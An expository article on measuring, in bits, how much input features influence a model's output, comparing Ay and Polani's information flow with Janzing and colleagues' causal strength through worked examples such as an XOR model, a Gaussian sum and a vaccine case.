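# Information flow in causal graphs as a measure of a feature's influence on a model's output

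## Causal graphs, interventions and information in bits

Information-flow measures quantify, in bits, how much one variable influences another in a system that has a causal graph, a diagram of which variables act on which. In machine learning, the system is usually a trained model together with its input features, and the aim is to measure how much each feature influences the model's output. Correlation between features makes this hard. For example, a lender's model may use both salary and bank balance. People with high salaries tend to have high balances, so some of the association between salary and the model's output comes from the balance. Existing measures of influence differ in how they treat this shared part.

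In this setting, a feature is a variable that the model takes as input, or a learned factor that determines such inputs. But according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers who study the inside of neural networks typically use the word for any meaningful information they can extract from a network's activations, whether or not some factor in the world generated it.

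### Graphs, mechanisms and do(x)

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, call a cause direct if intervening on it changes the distribution of the effect even while further interventions hold all other variables constant. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the rule by which it takes its value from them is its mechanism. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, writes the mechanism as a function of the parents and of background factors outside the model, which supply the randomness.

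Two small examples, PARITY and SCORE, are enough to tell the measures apart. Both have the same causal graph, with edges Z → X, X → output and Z → output.

- PARITY: Z is a fair coin. X copies Z, with error probability 0.1. The model returns Y = X XOR Z, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree.
- SCORE: X and Z are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The model returns S = X + Z. The mechanism of X is X = 0.8Z + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.36.

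The arrows into the output describe the model, so anyone with access to it can check them. The arrow Z → X is an assumption, because the same correlation between Z and X could come from an arrow in the other direction or from an unmeasured cause of both.

Given the graph, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism. For PARITY:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

The general version of this rule depends on the causal Markov condition, under which a variable, once its parents are known, is independent of everything not downstream of it. Janzing and colleagues assume this condition and also that no hidden variable acts on two or more of the measured ones.

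The intervention do(x) sets X to the value x from outside. Pearl defines it as an operation on the model: delete the function that normally determines X, put the constant x in its place, and leave everything else as it was. In the factorisation, one factor drops out:

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) · P(y | x, z)

Observing X = x differs from setting X to x, because the factor P(x | z) remains and the observation gives information about Z. In PARITY, if X = 1 is observed, Z is 1 with probability 0.9, so Y = 1 has probability 0.1. If X is set to 1, Z remains a fair coin and Y = 1 has probability 0.5. In SCORE, the mean of S among cases with X = x is 1.8x, while setting X to x gives a mean of x. The extra 0.8x comes from Z, which tends to be high when X is high.

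The formula needs P(y | x, z) for every combination of x and z, including combinations that never occur in the data. Janzing and colleagues point out that passive observation cannot supply the probabilities for those missing combinations, even if the graph is right. This is a real limitation for mechanisms in the outside world, but not for the model's own mechanism, because one can run the model on any input.

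A measure of causal strength distinguishes weak arrows from strong ones, but it adds no causal information beyond what the graph and mechanisms together already contain. One familiar measure is the average causal effect, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). In PARITY it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although flipping X flips Y whenever Z stays fixed. Janzing and colleagues reject the measure on a near-identical XOR example, and also because for real-valued outputs it captures only a shift of the mean. Quantities in bits respond to any change in a distribution, but using them does not by itself solve the problem in PARITY, which comes from averaging over Z.

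### Entropy and its relatives

The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. The output Y in PARITY, which equals 1 with probability 0.1, has 0.469 bits.

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another: I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z). In PARITY, X has 1 bit of entropy and 0.469 bits remain once Z is known, so I(X;Z) = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot be used to tell which variable is the cause.

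Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | Z), is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. In PARITY, if Z is known, learning X removes all 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y.

The relative entropy D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)] measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. If P is a coin with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 0.531 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.737 bits, so the order matters. Mutual information is the relative entropy from the joint distribution of two variables to the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same individual probabilities.

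For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum. Entropy can then be negative, but mutual information has the same meaning as before. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits.

### What observed dependence gets wrong

In both examples, a feature's mutual information with the output fails to measure its influence, though it is the obvious measure. In PARITY, Y equals 1 exactly when X miscopies Z. Copying errors are equally common for X = 0 and X = 1, so I(X;Y) = 0, and I(Z;Y) = 0 for the same reason. An analyst who screened features one at a time would discard both X and Z, even though together they determine Y.

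For SCORE, mutual information errs in the other direction. The variance of S is 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6, and the covariance of X with S is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The squared correlation is 1.8²/3.6 = 0.9, so I(X;S) = ½ log₂ 10, or about 1.66 bits. Part of this comes from Z, since a model that ignores X and returns Z alone still has mutual information of −½ log₂(1 − 0.64), about 0.74 bits, between X and its output. Subtracting 0.74 from 1.66 does not give X's own share, because the two figures belong to different models and mutual information does not add up across models.

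Conditioning on Z does not fix the problem. In PARITY it gives a plausible 0.469 bits, but this is only the entropy of the copying error. It falls to 0.081 bits if the error probability is lowered to 0.01, and to zero if the copy is perfect, even though the model has not changed. Janzing and colleagues use the perfect copy as their general argument against conditional mutual information as a measure of strength. In SCORE, I(X;S | Z) is infinite because, with Z known, X can be recovered from S to unlimited precision. To address these problems, Ay and Polani's information flow, Janzing and colleagues' causal strength and the intrinsic causal contribution all use interventions, though each intervenes on something different.

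### The Shapley value

Some measures must also divide a total among several features, and most use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. Let v(T) be the amount that a group T of contributors achieves. If n contributors join one at a time, the Shapley value of contributor i is the average increase in v when i joins, φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)], where the sum runs over all n! orders and T is the set of contributors that joined before i. Suppose A alone achieves 4, B alone achieves 2, and the two together achieve 10. A adds 4 when it joins first and 8 when it joins second, so its value is 6. B adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4, and the two values sum to 10.

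To explain a single prediction, v(T) is usually the model's expected output when the features in T take their actual values and the rest vary. The rest can vary in two ways, which correspond to observing and setting the features in T. In the observational version, they vary as they do among cases that share the values in T. In the interventional version, they vary as they do in the whole population. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on a model that returns X₁ and ignores X₂, where both are fair bits and always equal. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. The observational version credits each feature with 0.25, while the interventional version credits X₁ with the full 0.5 and X₂ with nothing. They consider the interventional result correct because an algorithm's inputs cause its output, however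 the features are related outside the computer.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between observational and interventional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. The observational version gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. On loan data, they reset hypothetical applicants' features to the average in order of Shapley value, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The observational ranking did better on a third task, finding the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. That result depends partly on the model they explained, a Lasso regression, which tends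 to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. A model that spreads its weights over the whole group would already share much of the credit among correlated genes.

The interventional version has a drawback too, because it evaluates the model on inputs that would hardly ever occur in the data. In SCORE, X = 2 with Z = −2 is such an input, since X − Z is 4 there and its standard deviation is 0.63. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats both versions as seriously flawed, the interventional one because of these out-of-distribution inputs and the other because it requires a further model of how the features relate. The underlying disagreement is about indirect influence, that is, whether a variable that a function ignores can deserve any credit for its result.

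### Model output and real-world outcome

The gene task differs from the loan task in its target. A model's output is what it returns for an input, while the real-world outcome is what the model is meant to predict, such as whether the borrower defaults. A feature can influence one without influencing the other.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, show this with small simulated systems, in which they compare a feature's true effect on the outcome with its importance under TreeSHAP, a Shapley-based method for models built from decision trees. A feature that is an effect of the outcome, as a symptom is of a disease, scores high on importance, but changing it does not change the outcome. A cause whose whole effect runs through a second feature that is also an input to the model scores low, but changing it would change the outcome a great deal. Both scores are correct as descriptions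 of the model, but a reader would be wrong to treat them as advice on what to change in the world.

Janzing and colleagues formally distinguish the true feature of an object from the value entered into the algorithm. Editing the entered value leaves the other inputs unchanged, but changing the true feature also changes its effects, which may include other inputs. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The model approves the loan if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. If only the entered salary changes, it must rise to $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which brings the total to $225,000.

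The same gap exists in both running examples. Adding 1 to Z at the input of SCORE raises S by 1, but adding 1 to Z in the world also raises X by 0.8, so S rises by 1.8. In PARITY, flipping Z at the input always flips Y, while flipping the actual coin also flips X and leaves Y unchanged, provided the copying error stays the same. These results for changes in the world depend on the assumed arrow Z → X. If the arrow ran from X to Z, changing Z in the world would not change X, and S in SCORE would rise by only 1, even though the observed data would be exactly the same.

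## Ay and Polani's information flow: mutual information under intervention

Two variables can share information without any of it passing from one to the other. For example, two newspapers can print the same agency report without either copying the other. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006; journal version 2008), Ay and Polani wanted a measure that counts only the information that passes along the arrows of a causal graph. They took the formula for mutual information, replaced the observed probabilities with interventional ones, and called the result information flow.

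Ay and Polani compare information flow to the flow of a river. To find out where the water goes, one can add a dye or a radioactive tracer that the river does not normally contain and look for it downstream. Similarly, one can trace information by injecting noise at one point, generated independently of everything else in the system, and measuring the mutual information between this noise and the other parts. Any information about the noise found elsewhere must have travelled there from the point of injection.

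The analogy fails for amounts. A small quantity of tracer is enough to work out the flow in the undisturbed river because flows of water add up, but information flows do not. In an XOR of two independent coins, for example, the flow from each coin to the output is zero, while the flow from both together is 1 bit. Injected noise therefore shows where information can travel, but not how much travels without the injection. For this reason Ay and Polani compute the flow from the graph and its mechanisms.

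### The definition

Let A, B and S be sets of variables with no member in common. The information flow from A to B, imposing S, is

I(A → B | do(S)) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ p(a | do(s)) D( P(B | do(a), do(s)) ‖ P*(B | s) )

where D is the relative entropy and P* is an average over the values of A:

P*(B | s) = Σₐ p(a | do(s)) P(B | do(a), do(s))

P(B | do(a), do(s)) is the distribution of B after setting A to a and S to s. The relative entropy measures how far this distribution is from its average over all values of A, so it is large when setting A to a has an unusual effect on B. The weights p(a | do(s)) are the probabilities of A's values when only S is set. The last average, over s, uses the observed frequencies of S.

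*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes the same quantity through an experiment that sets S to s, randomises A with probabilities p(a | do(s)), and takes the mutual information between A and B. For each s, this mutual information equals the entropy of the averaged distribution P* minus the average entropy of B once A is set, which is the easiest form to compute.

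If S is empty, the formula gives the total flow, which includes flow through intermediate variables. If S contains all variables other than A and B, it gives the direct flow. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, point out that imposing the other direct causes of B is enough to get the direct flow. For a model's output, these are the other input features.

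The two forms resemble the total effect and the controlled direct effect in mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect influence. But *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) finds the analogy hard to make formal, because no concise causal question has the information flow as its answer. A total effect is the answer to a question such as "how much would the outcome change if X went from 0 to 1?", whereas the flow averages over all values of X instead of comparing two.

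### Zero flow and missing paths

Ay and Polani prove that if every directed path from A to B runs through S, then B's distribution does not depend on the value of A when S is held fixed, whatever the graph's mechanisms are. They also prove the converse, that if some directed path avoids S, there are mechanisms under which A affects B with S fixed. For example, each variable on that path can copy the one before it.

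If the flow from A to B is positive, there must therefore be a directed path from A to B that does not pass through S. Mutual information can be positive without any directed path, as it can be between two effects of a common cause.

A flow of zero from A to B does not rule out a causal path between them, because influences along the path can cancel on average. The flow can also be zero when A changes B only for values of S that have probability zero, since each value s is weighted by p(s). Suppose a lender's model uses salary only when a certain flag is on, and the flag is always off in the data set. The flow from salary to the output, imposing the flag, is then zero because the "on" value has weight zero.

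For this reason, Ay and Polani's 2006 preprint allows zero flow to imply causal independence only if every value of S has positive probability. This condition is not quite sufficient, because the flow also weights the values of A by their probabilities. If X in PARITY were a perfect copy of Z, setting Z would leave X only one possible value, so the flow from X with Z imposed would be zero, as the conditional mutual information is.

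*Probabilistic and Graphical Models of Causality* (Niemiro, 2024) raises a further objection, that information flow can be zero even when an intervention has a drastic effect. Two trains leave neighbouring towns a minute apart and head towards each other on a line with two tracks. The first takes a track at random, and the second almost always takes the other one, so crashes are rare. If someone instead assigns the second train a fixed track, the trains crash half the time. The information flow from the second train's track to the crash is zero because this crash probability is the same for both tracks.

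PARITY has the same structure, since setting X to either value raises the probability that the output is 1 from 0.1 to 0.5. Information flow measures how the output depends on which value X is set to, so it does not capture an effect that setting X has regardless of the value.

Niemiro tries the obvious repair of comparing the distribution after the intervention with the observed one, which gives 0.737 bits in PARITY. But this figure grows without limit as the copying error shrinks, and is already 2.33 bits at an error probability of 0.01. He rejects the repair because a binary variable cannot carry more than 1 bit of information, and concludes that information theory and intervention are difficult to reconcile. That conclusion seems too strong, since a relative entropy need not be an amount of information about anything. But his example does show that a feature with zero total flow is not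 necessarily safe to intervene on.

### Same data, different flows

Ay and Polani illustrate the measure on a diamond of four binary variables. A fair coin W has two copies, C₁ and C₂, and both have arrows into an output:

W → C₁ → output and W → C₂ → output

In their first example, the output is C₁ XOR C₂. C₁ and C₂ both copy W, so the output is always 0, and the conditional mutual information between W and the output given C₂ is 0. Imposing a value on C₂ disconnects it from W, while C₁ still copies W. The output then equals W if the imposed value is 0, and the opposite of W if it is 1. In both cases W fully determines the output, and the flow is 1 bit.

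With nothing imposed, the flow from W to the output is 0 because the two paths cancel. Imposing a variable can therefore raise a flow, which blocking a channel in a river would not do. It can also lower one. In Ay and Polani's example, the source consists of two bits, one of which reaches the receiver directly and the other through an intermediate variable. If the bits are independent fair coins, the total flow is 2 bits, and imposing the intermediate variable reduces it to 1.

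The next example keeps the diamond and changes the rule for the output. There are two versions:

- Version 1: the output copies C₁ and ignores C₂.
- Version 2: the output copies C₁ if C₁ and C₂ agree. If they differ, it is a coin toss.

Since C₁ and C₂ never differ, the two versions produce exactly the same data, and they have the same graph. The conditional mutual information between C₁ and the output given C₂ is zero in both. But the flow from C₁ to the output, imposing C₂, is 1 bit in version 1 and about 0.31 bits in version 2. To calculate the second figure, suppose we set C₂ to 0. C₁ is still a fair coin, because it depends on W and not on C₂. If C₁ is 0, the output is 0, and if C₁ is 1, the output is a coin toss. The output is therefore 0 with probability 3/4, which gives it an entropy of 0.811 bits. Once C₁ is also set, the mean entropy is 0.5 bits. The flow is the difference between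 these entropies, and it is the same when C₂ is set to 1, by symmetry.

So even a complete and correct graph, together with unlimited data, does not determine the flow. One must also know what the mechanism does with combinations of inputs that never occur. Lizier and Prokopenko list the ways to find out. One can intervene and observe the result, or one can know the links and rules of the system in detail. In some cases one can also compute interventional probabilities from observed ones with the back-door adjustment,

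P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

where U is a set of variables that are not effects of X and that block every path into X through which a common cause could connect it to Y. But this works only if all the relevant combinations of x, u and y occur in the data, and in the diamond they do not.

Researchers can run a trained model on the missing combinations, but they may not be able to do the same for mechanisms in the outside world. For example, if doctors always prescribe two drugs together, a trial that separates them may be unethical.

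However, access to the model is not always enough to calculate the flow. The weights p(a | do(s)) and the behaviour of intermediate features depend on how the features act on one another, and those mechanisms lie outside the model. The flow can also depend on how the model treats inputs that are absent from the data. Two classifiers that agree on every case in the data can have flows of 1 and 0.31 bits only because they extrapolate differently. This is a real difference between the classifiers, but it may concern inputs that no user will ever submit.

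Data can be even less informative when the graph is uncertain too. Ay and Polani describe two binary sequences that start at different values and alternate between 0 and 1. Either each sequence copies the other's last value, or each inverts its own. An observer cannot tell these cases apart, but the flow between the sequences is 1 bit per step in the first case and 0 in the second. Transfer entropy, a widely used measure of how much one series helps predict another beyond what the other's own past predicts, is 0 in both.

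Lizier and Prokopenko found a milder form of the same discrepancy in a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update by a fixed rule based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under rule 54, the information flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits. The transfer entropy was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 when they also conditioned on the neighbour on the other side. Much of the pattern is a repeating background in which each cell's past almost completely predicts its future, so a neighbour adds almost nothing to the prediction, even though changing the neighbour would change the cell. They regard both measures as correct, transfer entropy for prediction and information flow for causal effect.

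### Computing the flow for a model

To estimate the total flow from a feature X to a model's output:

1. Draw a value x, usually from the observed distribution of X.
2. Set X to x. Draw the features that X does not affect from their usual joint distribution, without regard to x. Then let the descendants of X take new values from their mechanisms.
3. Run the model and record the probabilities of its possible outputs. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same x and average the results, which gives P(output | do(x)). Compute its entropy.
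4. Do this for many values of x. Average the output distributions over all of them, compute the entropy of the average, and subtract the mean of the entropies from step 3.

To impose other features S, we draw a value s from the observed distribution of S, hold it fixed throughout, and draw x from p(x | do(s)) in step 1. We then average over many values of s.

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) uses an estimator of this kind for learned factors that are independent by construction, so setting one does not change the others. One experiment used 100 draws of the factor of interest and, for each, 25 draws of the remaining factors.

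Small samples bias the estimate upwards, because an entropy estimated from few draws tends to be too low and step 4 subtracts such entropies. With 25 recorded outputs of PARITY for each draw of x, the estimated total flow from X would average about 0.03 bits even though the true value is 0, so an estimate of that size would not be evidence of influence.

In PARITY, the output is a fair coin after either intervention on X, so both entropies in step 4 are 1 bit and the total flow from X is 0. With Z imposed, the flow from X is 0.469 bits. This equals the conditional mutual information because Z has no causes in the graph, so setting it affects X exactly as observing it does.

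In SCORE, setting X to x gives S = x + Z, where Z has variance 1 and acts as noise. X also has variance 1, so the total flow from X to S is ½ log₂(1 + 1/1) = 0.5 bits, while the mutual information between them is 1.66 bits. Setting Z to z also changes X and gives S = 1.8z + N, where N has variance 0.36. The total flow from Z to S is therefore ½ log₂(1 + 3.24/0.36), or 1.66 bits. For Z, the flow and the mutual information are equal because Z has no causes in the graph and so shares none with the output.

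| Feature | Mutual information with output | Total flow | Flow with the other feature imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in PARITY | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Z in PARITY | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X in SCORE | 1.66 | 0.5 | infinite |
| Z in SCORE | 1.66 | 1.66 | infinite |

In the last column for PARITY, the value for Z is more than twice the value for X, even though XOR is symmetric in its inputs, because of the arrow Z → X. Setting Z leaves only the copying error as randomness in X, while setting X leaves Z a fair coin. Janzing and colleagues consider this dependence on the arrows between features a flaw in the measure.

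PARITY also shows that information flows don't always obey the chain rule for mutual information. Under that rule, the information X and Z together provide about the output equals the information from one alone plus what the other adds once the first is known, whichever comes first. The flow from X and Z together to the output is 0.469 bits. Starting with Z gives parts of 0 and 0.469 bits, which add up to that total, but starting with X gives 0 and 1, which add up to 1 bit.

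Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, acknowledges that we cannot expect the flow to obey a chain rule. He adds that an intervention perturbs the system, so it remains unclear how far such measures quantify the flow in the unperturbed system. The direct flow from Z illustrates this problem, because it is 1 bit while the output of the unperturbed system has only 0.469 bits of entropy.

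His alternative uses no interventions. It merges values of an input that have the same effect on the mechanism's output for every setting of the other inputs, then conditions on the merged values as usual. If a model does not use a feature, all the feature's values merge and its flow is zero, however closely it correlates with the features the model does use. The chain rule also holds.

The gain is smaller when the model uses every feature. In a sum such as SCORE, each value of X has a different effect, so no values merge. One version of Ay's measure then reduces to ordinary mutual information, which has the original difficulty with correlated features. In the other version, the information flow is zero until all the inputs are given.

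### Which input values to use

The model and the graph determine the distributions P(output | do(x)), but how much weight each x gets in the average is a separate choice. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) makes this choice explicit by specifying an intervention protocol, the distribution from which the intervened value is drawn. Ay and Polani's definition uses the distribution X has without intervention. Other options are a uniform distribution or the one that maximizes the flow. The maximum flow is called the channel capacity.

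The choice of distribution can greatly change the measured flow. Suppose 1% of applications carry a fraud flag and a model rejects exactly those. The flow from the flag to the decision is 0.081 bits with the observed distribution and 1 bit with a uniform distribution, which is also the capacity. Janzing and colleagues describe this as the difference between factual and potential influence. They prefer the observed distribution, partly because the effect of rare inputs is hard to estimate from sparse data.

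This reason matters little for a model, since one can run it on flagged applications any number of times. The choice then depends on purpose. The observed distribution suits an account of the decisions a model has made on its actual population. Capacity is more relevant if people can choose their inputs, for example when applicants learn which entries raise their score.

Niemiro sees the dependence on the observed distribution as a defect. In his example, X copies an almost constant variable. As that variable approaches a constant, the flow out of X goes to zero even if the next variable copies X perfectly, so the flow partly reflects how X gets its values and not only what X does. Capacity avoids this problem. In PARITY with Z imposed, it gives X the full 1 bit, the same as Z. Capacity does not change the total flow from X, which is zero for every input distribution because the output is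 a fair coin whatever X is set to.

For a continuous feature, the flow depends on how widely its values are spread. In SCORE, the total flow from X is ½ log₂(1 + v) bits if the values of X have variance v, so it rises from 0.5 to 1.16 bits when v goes from 1 to 4. The capacity is infinite unless one limits v. To use a uniform distribution, one must choose a range and also a scale, since a uniform distribution over salary gives a different flow from one over the logarithm of salary. The observed distribution requires neither choice.

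### Infinite flows

Ay and Polani define the flow for variables with finitely many values and expect it to extend naturally to continuous ones. For a deterministic model with a continuous output, however, the direct flow is often infinite. In SCORE with Z imposed, it is infinite for the same reason as the conditional mutual information. It would still be infinite if the model returned 0.000001·X + Z, so the measure could not rank the two models by the size of X's influence. The total flow is finite in SCORE only because Z varies and blurs the effect of X.

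One remedy, for classifiers, is to treat the output as a class label drawn at random with the model's probabilities, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do. With M classes, the flow then cannot exceed log₂ M bits, but this changes what the flow measures. Suppose the probability of approval is 0.6 for one value of a feature and 0.9 for the other, the two values are equally likely, and nothing else varies. The flow to a randomly drawn label is 0.811 − 0.720, or about 0.09 bits. If the output is the probability itself, the flow is 1 bit, because the two values produce different outputs. If the output is the more probable class, the flow is 0, because that class is "approve" for both values.

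A second remedy is to add noise to the output. With noise of variance σ², the direct flow from X in SCORE is ½ log₂(1 + 0.36/σ²). This is 2.6 bits for σ² = 0.01 and 5.9 bits for σ² = 0.0001, so the value means little without the noise level. Differences between features depend less on the noise level. The direct flow from Z exceeds that from X by 0.72 bits at the higher noise level and 0.74 bits at the lower one. Adding noise also makes the flow depend on the size of an influence again, so the flow from a feature with a weight of 0.000001 becomes practically zero.

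The third option is to bin the output, as Ay does in his later measure by dividing the possible outputs into finitely many sets. He leaves open what happens as the sets become finer. In SCORE, the direct flow from X is about 4.6 bits with bins of width 0.1, and each halving of the width adds about 1 bit. The total flow from X settles at 0.5 bits as the bins narrow. It is best to choose the bins based on how the score is used. If a lender sorts applicants into five risk bands, those bands are the natural bins, and a change in the score that never moves anyone to another band adds nothing to the measured flow.

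## Janzing and colleagues' causal strength: the cost of cutting an arrow

Information flow describes the influence of a variable, whereas Janzing and colleagues measure the influence of a single arrow in *Quantifying causal influences*. They define an arrow's causal strength as how much the system's joint distribution changes when they cut the arrow and replace the input it carried with random values. The measure is partly meant to help people who draw causal graphs decide which weak arrows to leave out.

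### Five postulates

Janzing and colleagues begin with five properties they expect a measure of causal strength to have. Let C(S) be the strength of a set of arrows S, and C(X → Y) the strength of one arrow.

- Markov condition: if C(S) = 0, the joint distribution satisfies the causal Markov condition for the graph without the arrows in S.
- Mutual information: if the whole graph is X → Y, then C(X → Y) = I(X;Y).
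- Locality: C(X → Y) depends only on the mechanism of Y and on the joint distribution of Y's parents, that is, on P(y | parents) and P(parents).
- Lower bound: C(X → Y) ≥ I(X;Y | other parents of Y).
- Heredity: if S is part of T and C(T) = 0, then C(S) = 0.

The first postulate means that one can safely delete an arrow of zero strength. This rules out the average causal effect as a measure of strength, because it is zero for X when the output is the XOR of two independent fair coins, X and Z. Deleting the arrow from X would imply that the output is independent of X given Z, but X determines the output once Z is known. Measures based on explained variance fail in the same way, because knowing X alone does not reduce the variance of the output.

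Under locality, the strength of X → Y does not depend on where X gets its values or on how the parents of Y affect one another. Janzing and colleagues argue that the measure should concern what passes from X to Y, not what reaches X from elsewhere. This is convenient for a trained model, because computing the strength of an arrow from a feature to the output requires the model and the joint distribution of its inputs, but no causal graph of the features.

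The arrow's strength should be at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Y's other parents, because once those parents are known, the arrow is the only remaining source of dependence between X and Y. The two should not have to be equal, because the conditional mutual information is zero when X is a perfect copy of another parent, however strong the arrow is.

Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five postulates, and they accept that the right measure may depend on its purpose. The lottery example in Schamberg and colleagues' *Direct and Indirect Effects* illustrates this for the mutual information postulate. Winning changes a person's spending a great deal, so the average causal effect is large. But so few people win that the mutual information between winning and spending is almost zero, at most 0.0000025 bits if one person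 in ten million wins. The average causal effect describes how a win changes the winner's spending, while the mutual information describes how much the lottery matters to spending across the population.

### The case against information flow

Janzing and colleagues test information flow on an XOR whose first input is a noisy copy of its second, as in PARITY. They criticize both the total flow from X and the flow with Z imposed.

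The total flow from X to the output is zero. This violates the lower bound, because the conditional mutual information is 0.469 bits. It also violates the Markov condition, because we cannot delete the arrow.

With Z imposed, the flow is 0.469 bits, but it goes to zero as the copying error does. In that limit the output is always 0. Janzing and colleagues object that the arrow from X is still needed to explain this, because without it the XOR would not return 0 for both values of Z. The flow with Z imposed also violates locality, because it depends on which input causes the other. If X caused Z and the joint distribution stayed the same, imposing Z would leave X a fair coin and the flow would be 1 bit.

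Users of information flow can reply that the total flow is meant to measure a variable's whole influence, including its indirect influence through other variables, and not the strength of a single arrow. The whole influence can be zero even if every arrow matters, as it is for Z in PARITY.

This reply works for Z but not for X, whose only route to the output is its own arrow. The total flow from X is zero because it averages over Z, not because two routes cancel. The reply also does not cover the flow with Z imposed, which measures direct influence. That flow compares the values X can still take after someone sets Z, while causal strength compares all the values X takes in the population. Comparing all the population values seems better for describing how a model uses X, since the model's rule does not change when X becomes a more accurate copy of Z.

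### Cutting the arrow

Janzing and colleagues think of the variables as devices and the arrows as wires between them. Suppose an attacker cuts the wire from X to Y and has to feed something into the loose end. The attacker sees only the values that arrive on this one wire, so the best available imitation is to draw values at random with their usual frequencies, P(X). The mechanism of Y then receives an independent copy of X. If Z stands for all the other parents of Y, the distribution of Y after the cut is

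P_cut(y | z) = Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | x′, z)

and the strength of the arrow is

C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, z) D( P(Y | x, z) ‖ P_cut(Y | z) )

where the sum runs over all x and z. X itself keeps its original value and still acts on any other effects it has. The strength is the average number of extra bits per case that one needs to encode the real values of Y with a code designed for the cut system.

In one of their examples, X is whether a person chooses to be vaccinated, Y is whether the person becomes infected, and Z is the person's age. Older people choose the vaccine more often, but it fails more often for them. Cutting X → Y means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age and choice.

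Suppose half the population is old, and 80% of the old and 20% of the young choose the vaccine. Half of all people are then vaccinated. Without the vaccine, everyone has a 40% risk of infection. The vaccine lowers this to 5% for the young but only to 30% for the old.

| Age and choice | Share of population | Risk if people get what they chose | Risk if doses are random | Relative entropy (bits) |
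|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, chooses vaccine | 10% | 5% | 22.5% | 0.171 |
| Young, declines | 40% | 40% | 22.5% | 0.110 |
| Old, chooses vaccine | 40% | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Old, declines | 10% | 40% | 35% | 0.008 |

The average of the last column, weighted by population share, is 0.065 bits. The young account for 0.061 bits of this, since the vaccine makes little difference to the old.

In PARITY, cutting the arrow from X to the output replaces that input with a fair coin independent of Z, so the output becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before the cut, X and Z determined the output. For every combination of X and Z, the relative entropy from that deterministic output to a fair coin is 1 bit. The strength of X → output is therefore 1 bit whatever the copying error, even if the copy is perfect. The arrow from Z also has a strength of 1 bit, so causal strength is the same for both inputs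 of the XOR, unlike information flow.

This strength is larger than the output's entropy of 0.469 bits, which is possible because causal strength is a distance between two distributions rather than a share of the output's uncertainty. The strength of an arrow from X still cannot exceed the entropy of X, which is at most 1 bit for a binary feature. This is because the random feed equals the original value x with probability P(x), so P_cut(y | z) is at least P(x) · P(y | x, z). Niemiro rejected his own repair of information flow because it could grow without limit, a problem that causal strength avoids.

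In SCORE, both arrows into the output have infinite strength, for the same reason that the direct flows are infinite. If we add noise of variance 0.01 to the output, each arrow has a strength of ½ log₂ 101, or 3.33 bits. With the same noise, the direct flows differ, at 2.60 bits from X and 3.33 bits from Z, although the model gives both features the same weight.

Mahadevan's *Asymptotic Causal Inference* (2021) allows other distances in place of relative entropy. One is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and never exceeds 1. Total variation is 0.5 for either arrow into the output of PARITY. In SCORE it is finite but uninformative, because it equals 1 for any non-zero weight on X.

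### Ignoring an arrow and cutting it

For an output with parents X and Z, Janzing and colleagues prove that

C(X → Y) = I(X;Y | Z) + D( P(Y | Z) ‖ P_cut(Y | Z) )

where the last term is an average over the values of Z. The conditional mutual information is the cost of ignoring the arrow, that is, of predicting Y from Z alone while the arrow continues to work. One would get the same figure by feeding the loose end with values drawn from P(x | z), but for this the attacker would need to see Z as well. The second term is the change that the cut causes in the relation between Z and Y.

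In the vaccine example, ignoring the arrow accounts for 0.043 bits. The remaining 0.022 bits come from changes in the infection rates of the two age groups. Random distribution gives more doses to the young, whose infection rate falls from 33% to 22.5%, and fewer to the old, whose rate rises from 32% to 35%.

In PARITY, the two terms are 0.469 and 0.531 bits. With a copying error of 0.01 they are 0.081 and 0.919 bits, and with a perfect copy they are 0 and 1 bits. The second term is zero if X and Z are independent, so causal strength equals the conditional mutual information for a model with independent features.

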